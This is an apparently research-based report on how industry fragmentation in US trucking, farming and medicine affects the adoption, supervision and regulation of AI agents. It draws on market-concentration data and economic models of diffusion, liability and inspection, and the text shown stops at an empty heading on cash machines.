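# How Fragmented Industry Structure Shapes the Speed and Safety of AI Agent Adoption

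## Fragmented industries, AI agents and how both are measured

An industry is fragmented when many small, independently owned firms share its market and none has a large part of it, and concentrated when a few firms hold most of the market. Trucking and farming in the United States are fragmented, as medical practice used to be and still is in some specialties. Freight railroads are concentrated. The distinction comes from the study of competition, but it is also relevant to how a new technology spreads and how carefully people use it. A railroad can equip its whole network after one decision at headquarters, while a comparable tool reaches trucking through hundreds of thousands of separate purchases, many by owners who also drive. Vendors now sell AI agents, systems that carry out work in software or machinery, to both kinds of industry.

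### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms in a market. For n firms of equal size, the index is n × (100/n)², or 10,000/n. A thousand equal firms give 10, four equal firms give 2,500, and a monopoly gives the maximum of 10,000. Squaring gives larger shares more weight. In *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, the U.S. Department of Justice gives the example of a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which scores 2,600, 100 points more than a market of four equal firms. US antitrust agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800. These thresholds come from the 2023 Merger Guidelines, which the second Trump administration's enforcers kept, according to The Global Legal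 Post.

A market's score depends on where the analyst draws its boundary. Patients look for a dermatologist near home, so a national figure can hide a local near-monopoly. *Health Care Consolidation* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, cites estimates that private equity-backed practices employed about 11 percent of US dermatologists in 2021, but more than half in 4 percent of metropolitan areas. If a single owner has more than half of a market, the market's HHI is above 2,500 no matter how the rest is divided.

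The index also does not measure how big the firms are. Four equal-sized barbershops in an isolated town score 2,500, the same as four equal-sized national airlines. ProMarket (2024) describes concentration as an indicator of potential harm to competition, which is narrower than a description of the firms themselves.

Firm size and industry concentration therefore vary separately. J.B. Hunt is a very large carrier in a fragmented industry, while a short-line railroad with a few dozen miles of track is a small firm in a concentrated one. Vendor concentration, the degree to which a few suppliers dominate sales to an industry, also varies separately. Trucks have many owners but few makers. AlphaLoops' *Fleet Equipment & Manufacturers Analysis* (2026), which uses federal registration records, attributes 30.0 percent of registered trucks to Freightliner, 13.3 percent to Kenworth, 12.1 percent to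 Peterbilt and 7.4 percent to Ford. These four brands contribute nearly 1,280 points to an HHI for trucks on the road.

Medicine has a less visible version of the same pattern. GAO describes management services organizations, companies that handle billing, bargaining with insurers and information technology for practices that may still belong to their doctors. The technology can include the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds a practice's patient records and that its AI tools must work with. One such organization, GI Alliance, supports more than 900 gastroenterologists, and the medical distributor Cardinal Health bought it in 2024. One company may therefore be choosing the software for all the practices it manages, even if they are formally independent.

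Studies of AI adoption often measure only one of these things. A survey that finds less AI in ten-person firms than in thousand-person firms is evidence about firm size, but it doesn't show that fragmented industries adopt slowly, because small firms may all buy from a vendor that does the difficult part for them.

### Agents, deployers and grades of use

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions in software or machinery, not just answering questions. A deployer is a business or professional that uses an AI system in its own work, whether a farmer with one subscription or a hospital system with thousands of doctors. A vendor is a company that builds or sells the system. European Union law calls the maker a provider.

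Figures for "AI use" can cover very different activities. The lightest is an employee using a chatbot. For example, a dispatcher asks it to draft an email to a freight broker, then reads the draft and sends it. Employees can start doing this without the owner's approval or even knowledge. The next grade is an agent that handles a business process. It might read load offers, negotiate a rate, book the load and issue the invoice, so a mistake can commit the firm to a contract before anyone there has looked at it. The heaviest grade is an autonomous machine, such as a driverless truck or tractor, where an error can injure people and the equipment costs far more than a software subscription. *Consolidation in Trucking* (Geurkink, 2026), a research note for private-market investors, suggests that smaller operators may be unable to obtain the capital and infrastructure for autonomous fleets, but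 this forecast has little bearing on chatbots.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology over time, from firm to firm and then within each firm. In a fragmented industry, its measured speed depends heavily on whether the measure counts firms or workers. Suppose an industry has 99 one-person firms and one firm with 901 workers, and only the large firm uses an agent. One percent of firms use it, but the employment-weighted rate, the share of workers employed at firms that use it, is 90.1 percent. Neither rate measures how many of the 901 workers use the agent themselves.

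### Trucking

According to the American Trucking Associations' *Economics and Industry Data*, almost 580,000 active US carriers owned or leased at least one tractor as of June 2025. Of these, 91.5 percent ran ten trucks or fewer and 99.3 percent ran 100 or fewer.

Other totals differ widely because they include different businesses. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck and bus safety, counted 787,189 active carriers in December 2023. This count covers interstate carriers, including some bus companies, and carriers that haul hazardous materials within a single state. Of these, 418,526 had one truck or other power unit and 5,062 had more than 100, according to FMCSA's *2024 Pocket Guide to Large Truck and Bus Statistics* (2025). FMCSA's *Registration Statistics* for June 2026, which also include the remaining carriers that operate within one state,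 put the total at about 2.09 million. Schabas and Goodall's *Owner-Operators' Outsized Impact On US Trucking Rates* excludes government fleets, non-freight carriers and carriers without tractors, and arrives at 385,000. An adoption rate for "trucking companies" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these populations it covers.

Counts of firms also overstate small firms' share of the industry. Schabas and Goodall calculate that carriers with fewer than five tractors operate 23 percent of the country's 2.1 million tractors. The gap between share of carriers and share of tractors is even wider for the smallest operators. In Heavy Duty Trucking's *2019 Fact Book* (2019), for-hire operations with one tractor made up 59.1 percent of carriers but held 8.1 percent of tractors. Small carriers' share is larger under a looser definition of "small". In *What Do New Small Carriers Mean For Trucking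 Capacity?*, Vise (2021) estimated from federal filings that for-hire carriers with up to 100 trucks had about 58 percent of trucks in late 2021.

Even so, trucking is not concentrated. Schabas and Goodall report that the five biggest fleets have 4 percent of tractors. With that share, the HHI can be at most 80, which it would reach if there were 125 equal fleets with 0.8 percent each.

Trucking may not stay this fragmented. Geurkink expects the cost of technology, equipment and compliance to push small carriers into mergers or out of business. FleetOwner's *Trucking By the Numbers 2025 Overview* concludes that larger fleets are already gaining ground, since single-truck fleets fell from 66.2 percent of carriers in its previous edition to 52.9 percent in this one. But a drop that large in one year seems more likely to reflect a change in which carriers were counted. In FMCSA's series, the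 single-truck share fell only from 54.8 to 53.2 percent between 2022 and 2023, and there were still 45 percent more single-truck carriers in 2023 than in 2019.

Freight railroads are the concentrated industry in this comparison, with a handful of companies running most of the main lines. According to FMCSA's guide, trucks carried 12.0 billion tons of freight in 2023, while railroads carried 1.1 billion.

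### Farming

The United States had 1,865,000 farms in 2025, 15,000 fewer than in 2024, according to the USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Farms and Land in Farms 2025 Summary* (2026). Nearly half had sales of less than $10,000, and 78.8 percent had sales of less than $100,000. The 9.9 percent with sales of $500,000 or more operated half of all farmland.

Output leans further towards the large farms. Lacy, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance*, sort farms by ownership and by gross cash farm income, which is revenue including government payments and contract fees. Their figures for 2024 are these:

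| Farm type | Share of farms | Share of farmland | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small family farms (under $350,000) | 86% | 40% | 17% |
| Midsize family farms ($350,000 to $999,999) | 6% | 18% | 18% |
| Large-scale family farms ($1 million or more) | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| Nonfamily farms (any income) | 3% | 9% | 14% |

An industry can be unequal without being concentrated. The 8,788 family farms with incomes of $5 million or more produce almost a fifth of the country's farm output, but they average only about $11 million each, or roughly 0.002 percent of the total. A typical farm in this group is too small to noticeably change a national HHI.

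Adoption rates for farms are hard to interpret because the official definition of a farm includes every place that sells, or normally would sell, at least $1,000 of agricultural products a year. On just over half of all farms, the principal producer is retired or has another main occupation. A survey that weights every farm equally therefore largely covers people who farm as a sideline, and a low rate of AI use among them would have little to do with how most food is grown.

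Poultry companies that contract with growers provide the concentrated case for comparison. Typically the company owns the birds and supplies the feed, and the farmer raises the birds for a fee in buildings the farmer owns. Lacy and colleagues link this arrangement to small family farms' unusually large share of poultry and egg production, which is 35 percent by value. The grower is still a small firm, but the large company may be able to specify the equipment.

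### Medical practice

Physicians are the borderline case. In the American Medical Association's (AMA) 2024 study, which surveyed 5,000 physicians, 47.4 percent worked in practices of ten or fewer doctors (Garvey, 2025, *Smaller share of doctors in private practice than ever before*). The share was 61.4 percent in 2012 and about 80 percent in the 1980s. Solo practice fell from 18.4 percent in 2012 to 11.9 percent in 2024, according to Becker's ASC Review's *How physician practice types have changed since 2012*.

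Ownership has also shifted. In the AMA data, the share of physicians in private practice fell from 60.1 percent in 2012 to 42.2 percent in 2024. Over the same period, the share in hospital-owned practices rose from 23.4 to 34.5 percent, and the share working directly for a hospital more than doubled, to 12.2 percent. Private practice varies considerably by specialty, and 70.4 percent of ophthalmologists were still in it.

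The Physicians Advocacy Institute's *PAI-Avalere Health Report on Physician Employment Trends and Practice Acquisitions* estimates that hospitals and other corporate entities employed 82.0 percent of physicians in January 2026, which leaves far fewer independent doctors than the AMA's estimate. The later date explains little of the gap, because the institute's 2024 figures already showed only about 22 percent of physicians as independent. GAO attributes such differences mainly to method. The AMA asks doctors who owns their practice, while the institute uses a commercial database and counts some doctors who are only affiliated with a hospital system as employees. Becker's ASC Review's *Only 1 in 5 physicians is independent* points out that the database may also misclassify physician-owned professional corporations as corporate-owned. The institute probably undercounts doctors who own their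 practices. But some independent practices hand so much over to management companies that the AMA's figure may overstate how many doctors choose their own software.

Small size and independence only partly overlap. A six-doctor office may belong to a hospital system, whose technology department would then probably decide which AI tools the doctors get. Hospital systems, which are concentrated at least within local markets, are the comparison group here. According to GAO's reading of the studies, at least 47 percent of physicians were employed by or affiliated with a hospital system in 2024, up from less than 30 percent in 2012.

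### Four questions for the evidence

The most obvious question is whether AI agents spread more slowly through fragmented industries, and at which grade of use. The answer depends largely on the adoption threshold, the smallest firm size at which the savings from a technology cover its costs. In trucking, an agent that paid off only for carriers with five or more tractors would be uneconomic for most carriers, but carriers of that size own 77 percent of tractors. Regulators can also require firms below the threshold to adopt a technology. Since December 2017, most US carriers have had to use an electronic logging device (ELD), which records drivers' working hours.

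Safety practice is separate from adoption speed, because a firm can adopt agents quickly and carelessly. The evidence on safety covers who tests an agent before use, who checks its work and who can stop it. It also covers firms' incentives. A small firm may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets and too little insurance to pay for the harm it may cause, so it has less to lose from a serious accident.

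Lock-in occurs when a deployer depends on a vendor because switching to another costs too much. A common failure is a single fault that hits many deployers at once because they share a vendor or model. Having thousands of independent owners does not protect an industry from a common failure if they all run the same software.

The remaining question is regulatory reach, meaning which deployers a law covers and which of those an inspector will ever visit. In trucking, for example, federal and state governments had 13,564 safety inspectors in 2023, not all of them full-time, or about one for every 58 carriers in FMCSA's count. They carried out about three million inspections that year, which examined vehicles, drivers or both, but not the software that booked the loads.

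## Economic models of adoption, care and enforcement among many small firms

Economists studied adoption, safety and inspection long before vendors sold AI agents, using examples such as machine tools, bank payments and power plants. In their models, fragmentation can slow the adoption of a technology or make its use less careful. Sometimes the outcome depends instead on other factors, such as how a vendor sets its prices or how much an owner stands to lose.

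### Why firms adopt at different times

A firm considering a new technology chooses between adopting it now and waiting, since it can still adopt later. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, point out that the benefits arrive over many years, while much of the cost, especially the effort of learning, comes at the start and can't be recovered. A firm that is unsure of the benefits may therefore gain by waiting. Suppose an agent costs $1,000 to set up and is equally likely to be worth $3,000 or nothing. Setting it up now brings an average net gain of $500. Waiting until others have found out whether it works, and setting it up only if it does, brings an average of $1,000, minus whatever the firm loses through the delay.

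Waiting to adopt agents is especially attractive in a fragmented industry. A carrier with 5,000 trucks can try an agent on 50 of them and apply what it learns to the rest, so it keeps much of the value of its trial. An owner with one truck who tries the agent mostly helps competitors, and could learn nearly as much by letting one of them go first.

Karshenas and Stoneman's *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects* separates four reasons why firms adopt a technology at different dates. Rank effects come from differences between firms. Some firms, often the larger ones, gain more from the technology and will buy it at a higher price, and the others follow as the price falls. If the technology has economies of scale, fragmentation slows adoption because most firms rank near the bottom.

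Rose and Joskow argue in *The Diffusion of New Technologies* that standard models can overstate the effect of firm size on adoption, because large firms buy more often and so have more occasions to adopt. If a buyer has a 5 percent chance of choosing the new technology at each purchase, a firm that makes 20 purchases a year has a 64 percent chance of adopting it within the year, while a firm that makes one has a 5 percent chance. Purchase frequency matters more for driverless trucks, which an owner would normally consider when replacing an old truck, than for software that anyone can subscribe to at any time.

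Stock effects work through prices. As more firms adopt, their costs fall, the industry produces more and its prices drop, so the next adopter gains less. Reinganum (1981), in *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, showed that this alone can spread adoption out over time, even if all firms are identical and know exactly what the technology is worth. Suppose, for example, that the first adopter gains $5,000 a year, the second $4,000 and the third $3,000, while the annual cost of the technology starts at $4,500 and falls by $1,000 each year. One firm adopts in the first year. A second would lose $500 by adopting that year, so it waits until the cost falls to $3,500, and the third waits a year longer. Reinganum found that firms still adopt in sequence in the limiting case of infinitely many firms. Slow diffusion alone therefore does not show that late adopters are badly informed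 or too small.

Fragmentation has a mixed influence on the stock effect. One more small carrier adopting an agent doesn't change freight rates, but adoption by thousands might. The effect is also weaker for firms that can't expand. If an agent saves an owner-driver $1,000 a year, it saves that amount at any freight rate, as long as the truck keeps running.

Order effects are the lasting advantages of adopting early, such as getting the best sites or hiring scarce skilled workers. With two firms, they can lead to a race. Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* analyzes a game in which the first firm to adopt can expect substantial profits at its rival's expense, and each firm must weigh that against the cost of adopting early. A carrier with five trucks has little hope of shutting out thousands of rivals, so fragmentation weakens this reason to adopt early. The reason may still apply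 locally, for example if the first clinic in a town to use an agent to answer calls at night wins patients who then stay.

The epidemic effect is the spread of information from users to non-users. In the simplest model, new adoptions per year equal θ × (S/N) × (N − S), where N is the number of firms, S is the number already using the technology and θ is the rate at which contact leads to adoption. Adoption takes ln(N − 1)/θ years to spread from one firm to half of all firms. If θ is 0.5, that is about 4 years in an industry of ten firms and 26 years in an industry of 500,000. Nearly all of this difference comes from starting with a single user. If a vendor signs up 1 percent of firms at launch, reaching half takes about nine years whether there are 1,000 firms or 500,000. In that case, fragmentation slows the spread only if small owners have fewer contacts with users or believe them less.

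Karshenas and Stoneman's data on computer-controlled machine tools in Britain support the rank and epidemic effects but give little support to the stock and order effects. If AI agents follow the same pattern, the main obstacles in fragmented industries would be costs that small firms can't spread and the time it takes for reliable information to reach them.

### Competition, market power and network benefits

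Economists have long disputed whether competition itself encourages new technology. Kenneth Arrow argued in a 1962 essay that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a competitive industry does, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace profits it already had. For example, a service might cost $100 a unit to supply, with customers buying 100 units at a price of $100, 50 at $150 and none at $200. A monopolist would charge $150 and earn $2,500. An invention that cuts the cost to $90 would raise its profit to $3,025, a gain of $525. In a competitive industry, an inventor could charge the firms up to $10 a unit to use the invention and earn about $1,000.

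The inventor in Arrow's argument is more like an AI vendor than a trucking company. The argument gives a reason to expect vendors to build for fragmented industries, but it doesn't show that an individual owner gains much by buying. The vendor can charge for much of the saving, and competition may force carriers to pass the rest on to their customers. Owners could have a stronger motive to buy if they fear that freight rates will fall while their own costs stay the same.

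Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that large firms with some market power can pay for risky projects out of their profits and keep enough of the gains to make the risk worthwhile. For a business that buys its technology, the nearest equivalent is being able to survive a few failed pilots before one succeeds, which takes money more than market power. J.B. Hunt, for example, can afford failed pilots even though trucking as a whole is fragmented.

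Models of adoption also differ on whether industry concentration speeds adoption. Karshenas and Stoneman cite Reinganum's argument that firms in a concentrated industry adopt faster because they keep more of the gains from lower costs. They contrast it with an argument by the economist Herman Quirmbach, in which a few firms cooperate to delay adoption and protect the profits from their existing equipment.

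Concentration has a clearer advantage when a technology becomes more useful as more firms use it. *Network Externalities in the Market for Electronic Check Payments* (Stavins, 2003) explains that a competitive firm ignores the benefit its adoption brings to others, while a monopolist takes all of it into account. Suppose a system that lets agents exchange load offers costs $100 per truck, and each truck that joins brings $80 to its owner and $50 to the owners of other trucks. A one-truck carrier would stay out because it would receive only $80. A company that owns half of the other trucks would also receive $25 of the $50, for a total of $105, so it would join.

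Stavins found no evidence of such network effects in the electronic check services she tested, which banks used mainly in their back offices. By the same reasoning, network effects should be weak for an agent that drafts invoices and stronger for one that negotiates with other firms' agents. A dominant vendor or freight broker, like a dominant carrier, could give small carriers a discount to join and recover the money once the network is large. Concentration among vendors or brokers would then help adoption even if the carriers stayed small.

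### The adoption threshold

The rank effect is easy to calculate when a technology has a fixed cost. If the technology costs a carrier F dollars a year regardless of fleet size and saves s dollars a year per truck, adoption breaks even at F/s trucks. With a fixed cost of $20,000 and a saving of $1,000 per truck, the threshold is 20 trucks.

Now suppose a vendor takes over most of the fixed work and charges $720 per truck, which leaves the carrier with a fixed cost of $1,000. Each truck now brings a net saving of $280, so the threshold is $1,000/$280, or 3.6, and adoption pays from four trucks. The annual gains or losses for carriers of different sizes are these:

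| Trucks | Own system | Subscription |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$19,000 | −$720 |
| 4 | −$16,000 | $120 |
| 20 | $0 | $4,600 |
| 100 | $80,000 | $27,000 |

The subscription makes adoption profitable for many more carriers, but larger carriers still gain more per truck. A carrier with 27 or more trucks does better with its own system. At 100 trucks it gains $800 per truck, while a four-truck carrier gains $30. A one-truck carrier, the most common kind in the FMCSA's count, would still lose money by subscribing.

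Small shortfalls in savings also raise the threshold sharply. If the agent saves $900 per truck instead of $1,000, the subscription pays off only for fleets of six or more trucks, and if it saves $750, only for fleets of 34 or more. An owner who can't tell in advance how much the agent will save has a good reason to wait, even with a fleet that would be large enough at the expected savings.

The remaining $1,000 represents work that the vendor can't fully do for the customer. Someone has to connect the agent to the firm's own records, and a vendor may have a ready-made connection for a popular accounting package but not for an owner's spreadsheet. Someone has to learn what kinds of mistakes the agent makes and check for them. The people who use it need training, and more training when the product changes. If an owner's time is worth $50 an hour, $1,000 covers 20 hours of this work a year.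 Some of the checking grows with the number of loads, so it also reduces the saving per truck.

Vendors can lower the threshold by spreading development costs across many customers. A development cost of $20 million a year comes to $200 per truck if the vendor serves 100,000 trucks, no matter how many companies own them. The cost of finding and supporting customers, however, depends on the number of owners. If it is $300 per customer, it adds $3 per truck for a 100-truck carrier and $300 for a one-truck carrier. Vendors therefore have a reason to sell to large fleets first, unless small owners can sign up without help or an intermediary such as a freight broker brings in many of them at once.

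*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much difference pooling could make for computer vision, or AI that interprets images, in tasks such as spotting defective products. Its model compares the wages a system would save with the cost of training it to the accuracy the task requires. If every firm had to build its own systems, more than 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing, and automation would be worthwhile for 10.8 percent of the work computer vision could do, measured by wages. If all the firms in an industry group could share one system for each task, that figure would rise to 96.7 percent.

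These figures estimate how much automation would be profitable, not how much firms have adopted. Li and colleagues consider sharing within an industry realistic in the near future, but their calculation treats the whole industry group as a single decision maker. In practice, vendors must persuade each firm separately and make a profit, and each customer still has its own setup and checking costs. The estimate for firms acting alone is low, perhaps too low where an ordinary AI model can do the job without special training. The comparison is stronger evidence that sharing matters a great deal than that small firms will soon automate nearly everything they could.

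### Incentives to take care

Liability law encourages care by making people pay for the harm they cause, but it works less well when they are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay in full. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who will treat an accident that causes $100,000 of liability exactly like one that causes $30,000. In Shavell's model, the socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care and L is the harm. A risk-neutral person whose assets, y, are less than L instead minimizes x + p(x)y.

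Suppose a small carrier uses an agent that could contribute to a serious crash, perhaps by scheduling trips too tightly. There is a 2 percent chance each year of $2 million in harm, and a $10,000 precaution would cut it to 1 percent. The precaution saves society $20,000 a year in expected harm, twice what it costs. But if the owner has $200,000 in assets and no insurance, the precaution reduces the owner's expected payments by only $2,000. The owner would need at least $1 million in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

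This figure assumes strict liability, under which the owner pays for any harm caused. Under a negligence rule, an owner who has taken proper care pays nothing, so the precaution removes the whole 2 percent risk of liability instead of half of it, and pays for itself once the owner has $500,000 in assets. Shavell shows more generally that the problem is milder under negligence but doesn't go away. The advantage of negligence also depends on courts being able to determine what proper care is, which may be hard for a new kind of agent.

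An industry's fragmentation affects the judgment-proof problem only through the assets of its firms. Large firms can be judgment-proof too. Shavell's other example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets whose nuclear plant could cause billions of dollars in losses. Most small firms, meanwhile, can pay for small harms. If an agent books one load at a bad rate, the carrier might lose $1,500 and would have to cover the loss itself. The problem is most serious where small firms use agents that can cause large injuries, as with autonomous machines and some medical decisions.

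Insurance can restore the incentive, but only if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. With full coverage and a fair premium, the carrier in the example would pay $40,000 a year without the precaution and $20,000 with it, so it would take the precaution. If the insurer can't tell who takes the precaution and charges everyone the same, the precaution saves the carrier nothing. Shavell notes that insurers can check the installation of a safety device more easily than a person's behavior. An insurer might similarly confirm that a carrier has switched on an agent's approval step, but not that the dispatcher reads anything before clicking "approve", though detailed logs could help with this.

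Firms with few assets also have less reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium covers losses they would never have paid. Governments can make coverage compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. But Shavell (*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, 2005) warns that such rules may keep some low-asset parties out of an activity when society would be better off letting them in. In a fragmented industry, this could affect a large share of firms.

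Other careless users escape liability because nobody traces the harm to them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate these cases from insolvency, which earlier writers had often treated as the same problem. If victims identify the responsible firm only half the time, doubling the damages can restore its incentive to take care, provided that it can pay them, but doubling does nothing to a firm that already can't pay. A patient harmed by an error in an AI-written medical note may never learn where the error came from, and this could happen at a large hospital as easily as at a small practice.

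Supervision brings back the problem of fixed costs. If testing an agent and monitoring its work properly costs $30,000 a year, that is $300 per truck for a fleet of 100 and $7,500 for a fleet of four. A vendor can do the tests that are the same for every customer, but it can't easily check whether the agent has misunderstood a particular firm's contracts. A small firm may therefore adopt an agent because the subscription is cheap, but skip the more expensive supervision.

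A good reply to this pessimism is that owner-operators risk more than their money. A driver who owns the truck may be injured or killed in the crash, a risk the manager of a large fleet doesn't face. A doctor in a small town may lose patients after a bad mistake. In the example, the owner had $200,000 at stake and needed $1 million at stake for the precaution to be worthwhile. An owner who counted the injury as another $800,000 loss would take the precaution.

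How much this helps depends on the technology. An owner who drives the truck can be hurt in a crash, but a driverless truck removes that risk to the owner while other people on the road remain exposed. Reputation encourages care only if customers know which firm they are dealing with and hear about its mistakes, which is more likely for a family doctor than for a carrier that finds loads through brokers.

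Large firms also have a judgment-proof problem, since their employees usually can't pay for a major accident either. The usual legal remedy is vicarious liability, which makes the employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, explains that this gives the employer a reason to supervise them. But monitoring may also produce evidence that others can use against the employer. A company deciding how much of an AI agent's activity to record faces a similar conflict.

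### The cost of inspecting small firms

If liability doesn't produce enough care, a regulator can require it directly. Shavell counts this as one way to deal with judgment-proof firms, though it is limited by how well the regulator can design the rules. The regulator must also find out which firms are following the rules, and this is more expensive when there are many firms.

Suppose an inspector spends f dollars per trucking firm to arrange the visit, travel and learn how the firm works, plus v dollars for each truck whose records the inspector examines. For a firm with q trucks, the cost per truck is f/q + v. If f is $1,000 and v is $50, an inspection costs $60 per truck at a 100-truck firm and $550 per truck at a two-truck firm.

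Suppose the regulator has $1 million a year to oversee 10,000 trucks. If the trucks belong to 100 carriers with 100 trucks each, inspecting all of them costs $600,000. If they belong to 5,000 carriers with two trucks each, it costs $5.5 million, so the budget covers only about 18 percent of the carriers. That reduces the expected penalty from a $20,000 fine to about $3,600. To bring the expected penalty back to $20,000, the regulator would have to raise the fine to about $110,000, which many two-truck carriers couldn't pay.

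The calculation depends on where the inspection happens. A roadside inspector examines whichever truck passes, so the cost per truck depends little on who owns it. Evidence about how a carrier uses a dispatch agent is more likely to be in the carrier's office or software account, where the fixed cost of an inspection, f, applies. If the regulator could obtain standardized logs electronically, f might fall substantially.

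### Lighter rules and duties on intermediaries

One response is to set looser rules for small firms. *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) analyzes rules that become stricter as firms get larger. In its model, regulators tax firms to reduce the harm that firms do to others, and collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money. If compliance costs larger firms less relative to their size, tiered rules can sometimes make some people better off than a uniform rule would, without making anyone worse off.

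The reasoning is similar to that behind the adoption threshold. Suppose that each year a rule about AI agents costs each firm $5,000, costs the agency $1,000 per firm, and prevents $300 of harm per truck. The total cost is $6,000 per carrier, whether the rule prevents $30,000 of harm at a carrier with 100 trucks or $600 at a carrier with two. The rule is worth its cost only for carriers with at least 20 trucks.

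In an industry as fragmented as US trucking, though, a 20-truck cutoff would exempt more than 90% of carriers. It would also give a 19-truck carrier a reason not to grow and a 25-truck carrier a reason to split in two. If small firms are less careful than large ones, they cause more harm per truck, and the cutoff should be lower. With $600 of preventable harm per truck, for example, it falls to ten trucks.

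Another response is to put duties on companies that small firms depend on. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Standard examples include accountants and lawyers who can refuse to help a client commit fraud. For AI agents, the gatekeeper might be a vendor that can suspend an account, an insurer that can refuse coverage or a broker that can stop offering loads. Inspecting ten vendors is much cheaper than inspecting 5,000 carriers, and a vendor is more likely to be able to pay for serious harm.

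A gatekeeper must be able to see misconduct as well as stop it. Kraakman notes, in discussing employers, that making someone liable for people they can't monitor is unlikely to reduce accidents, and can even reduce safety if the careless people then expect to pay less themselves. A vendor can see that its agent planned a trip, and perhaps that a user approved it within two seconds, but it may not know whether the driver had slept. Duties on vendors are therefore better suited to product faults and settings the vendor controls than to careless use.

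Gatekeepers also have interests of their own. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists several known weaknesses of such duties in corporate law. Gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch, and may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing. When several gatekeepers are involved in the same transaction, they may leave gaps in oversight. A vendor that earns $720 a year per truck loses money whenever it cuts off a careless carrier. If that carrier also has a broker and an insurer, the vendor, broker and insurer might each assume that one of the others is checking.

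Tuch discusses a milder duty, proposed by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, under which gatekeepers report their suspicions to a regulator and receive immunity in return. Tuch supports the idea but finds the immunity hard to design. Narrow immunity makes reporting one more burden on the gatekeeper, while broad immunity gives a gatekeeper that has filed a report less reason to keep looking for problems. A reporting duty for AI vendors would raise the same difficulty, and the regulator would still need enough staff to act on the reports.

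### How agents could favor large firms

This section has so far treated the number and size of firms as fixed, but agents might change both. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, start from the old economic question of why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. One common answer is that large organizations are hard to coordinate, because managers can't pass on everything they know and employees don't always do what the firm wants. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers may be able to train them not to shirk. If that removes some of the usual limits on size, firms could grow much larger.

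Agents might also improve with use. A firm with many agents collects more data from their work, can use it to improve them and can copy each improvement to all of them, which would give the largest firms a growing cost advantage. Hadfield and Koh also describe a model in which falling coordination costs cause a sudden shift from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. They present all this as possibilities for economists to study, and caution that large firms don't necessarily have market power and that market power doesn't necessarily harm consumers.

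Agents could also help keep an industry fragmented. Hadfield and Koh also expect agents to make it easier to search for products and compare prices. When it costs less for firms to deal with each other, they have less need to do everything in-house. A small carrier whose agent can find loads, negotiate rates and chase payments has less need to join a big fleet. Vendors that learn from thousands of small customers may also capture the benefits of data. The vendors would then become more concentrated while the industry they serve stays fragmented.

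A simple cost formula shows how these forces can offset each other. Suppose a carrier with n trucks pays F dollars a year in fixed costs, plus bn dollars a year per truck for coordination. Its overhead per truck is F/n + bn, which is lowest when n is the square root of F/b. If F is $20,000 and b is $2, the cheapest fleet size is 100 trucks. Agents that cut b to 50 cents, as in the argument for larger firms, raise the cheapest size to 200. A subscription that cuts F to $5,000 but leaves b at $2 lowers it to 50. If both changes happen, it stays at 100.

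## Past technologies in fragmented and concentrated markets

Researchers usually test these theories with a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a firm that hasn't yet adopted a technology will do so in a given period. The model relates this chance to conditions such as firm size and market concentration, and it includes firms that still hadn't adopted when the study ended.

If each firm in a market has a 10 percent chance of adopting a new technology each year, it takes about 6.6 years for half of them to adopt it. At 20 percent, it takes about 3.1 years. In studies of shops, banks, factories and power companies, larger firms were usually more likely to adopt in a given year. Market concentration raised the chance of adoption in some markets and lowered it in others.

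### Grocery scanners

*A Dynamic Analysis of the Adoption of a New Technology* (Levin, Levin and Meisel, 1987) fitted two hazard models to the spread of optical scanners through the food store industry. At first, firms adopted sooner in less concentrated markets and in places with higher incomes and wages. Leading firms with large stores also adopted early if they were not part of a chain. Later, as other firms followed, concentration, market share and size made less difference.

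An unconcentrated market can still have a leading firm. If the leader has 15 percent of sales and 17 competitors have 5 percent each, the HHI is only 650. The result suggests that having a large share of a market and operating in a concentrated market can have opposite effects on adoption. It is weaker evidence about the effect of firm size because, as Rose and Joskow point out, the study recorded whether a firm's average store was large rather than the size of the whole firm.

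A firm that has adopted a technology may still use it in only a small part of its business. *Market Structure, Uncertainty, and Intrafirm Diffusion* (Levin, Levin and Meisel, 1992) studies how scanners spread within firms, using monthly data on 63 grocery chains in 32 large US cities. Chains with larger market shares installed their first scanners sooner but extended them to their other stores more slowly. Chains that started later than their competitors extended them faster, perhaps because the early adopters had already shown that scanners worked.

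Suppose a chain with 100 stores starts installing scanners in ten stores a year, and a chain with ten stores starts three years later and equips five a year. Five years after the large chain started, it has scanners in half of its stores, and the small chain has them in all of its stores. A study of the spread across firms would record only that the large chain adopted three years earlier.

The same problem affects figures on AI agents. A carrier with 5,000 trucks counts as an adopter once one of its offices tries an agent, while an owner-driver who starts using the same agent has adopted it for the whole business. Comparing adoption rates among large and small firms can therefore make large firms look further ahead than they are.

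### Cash machines

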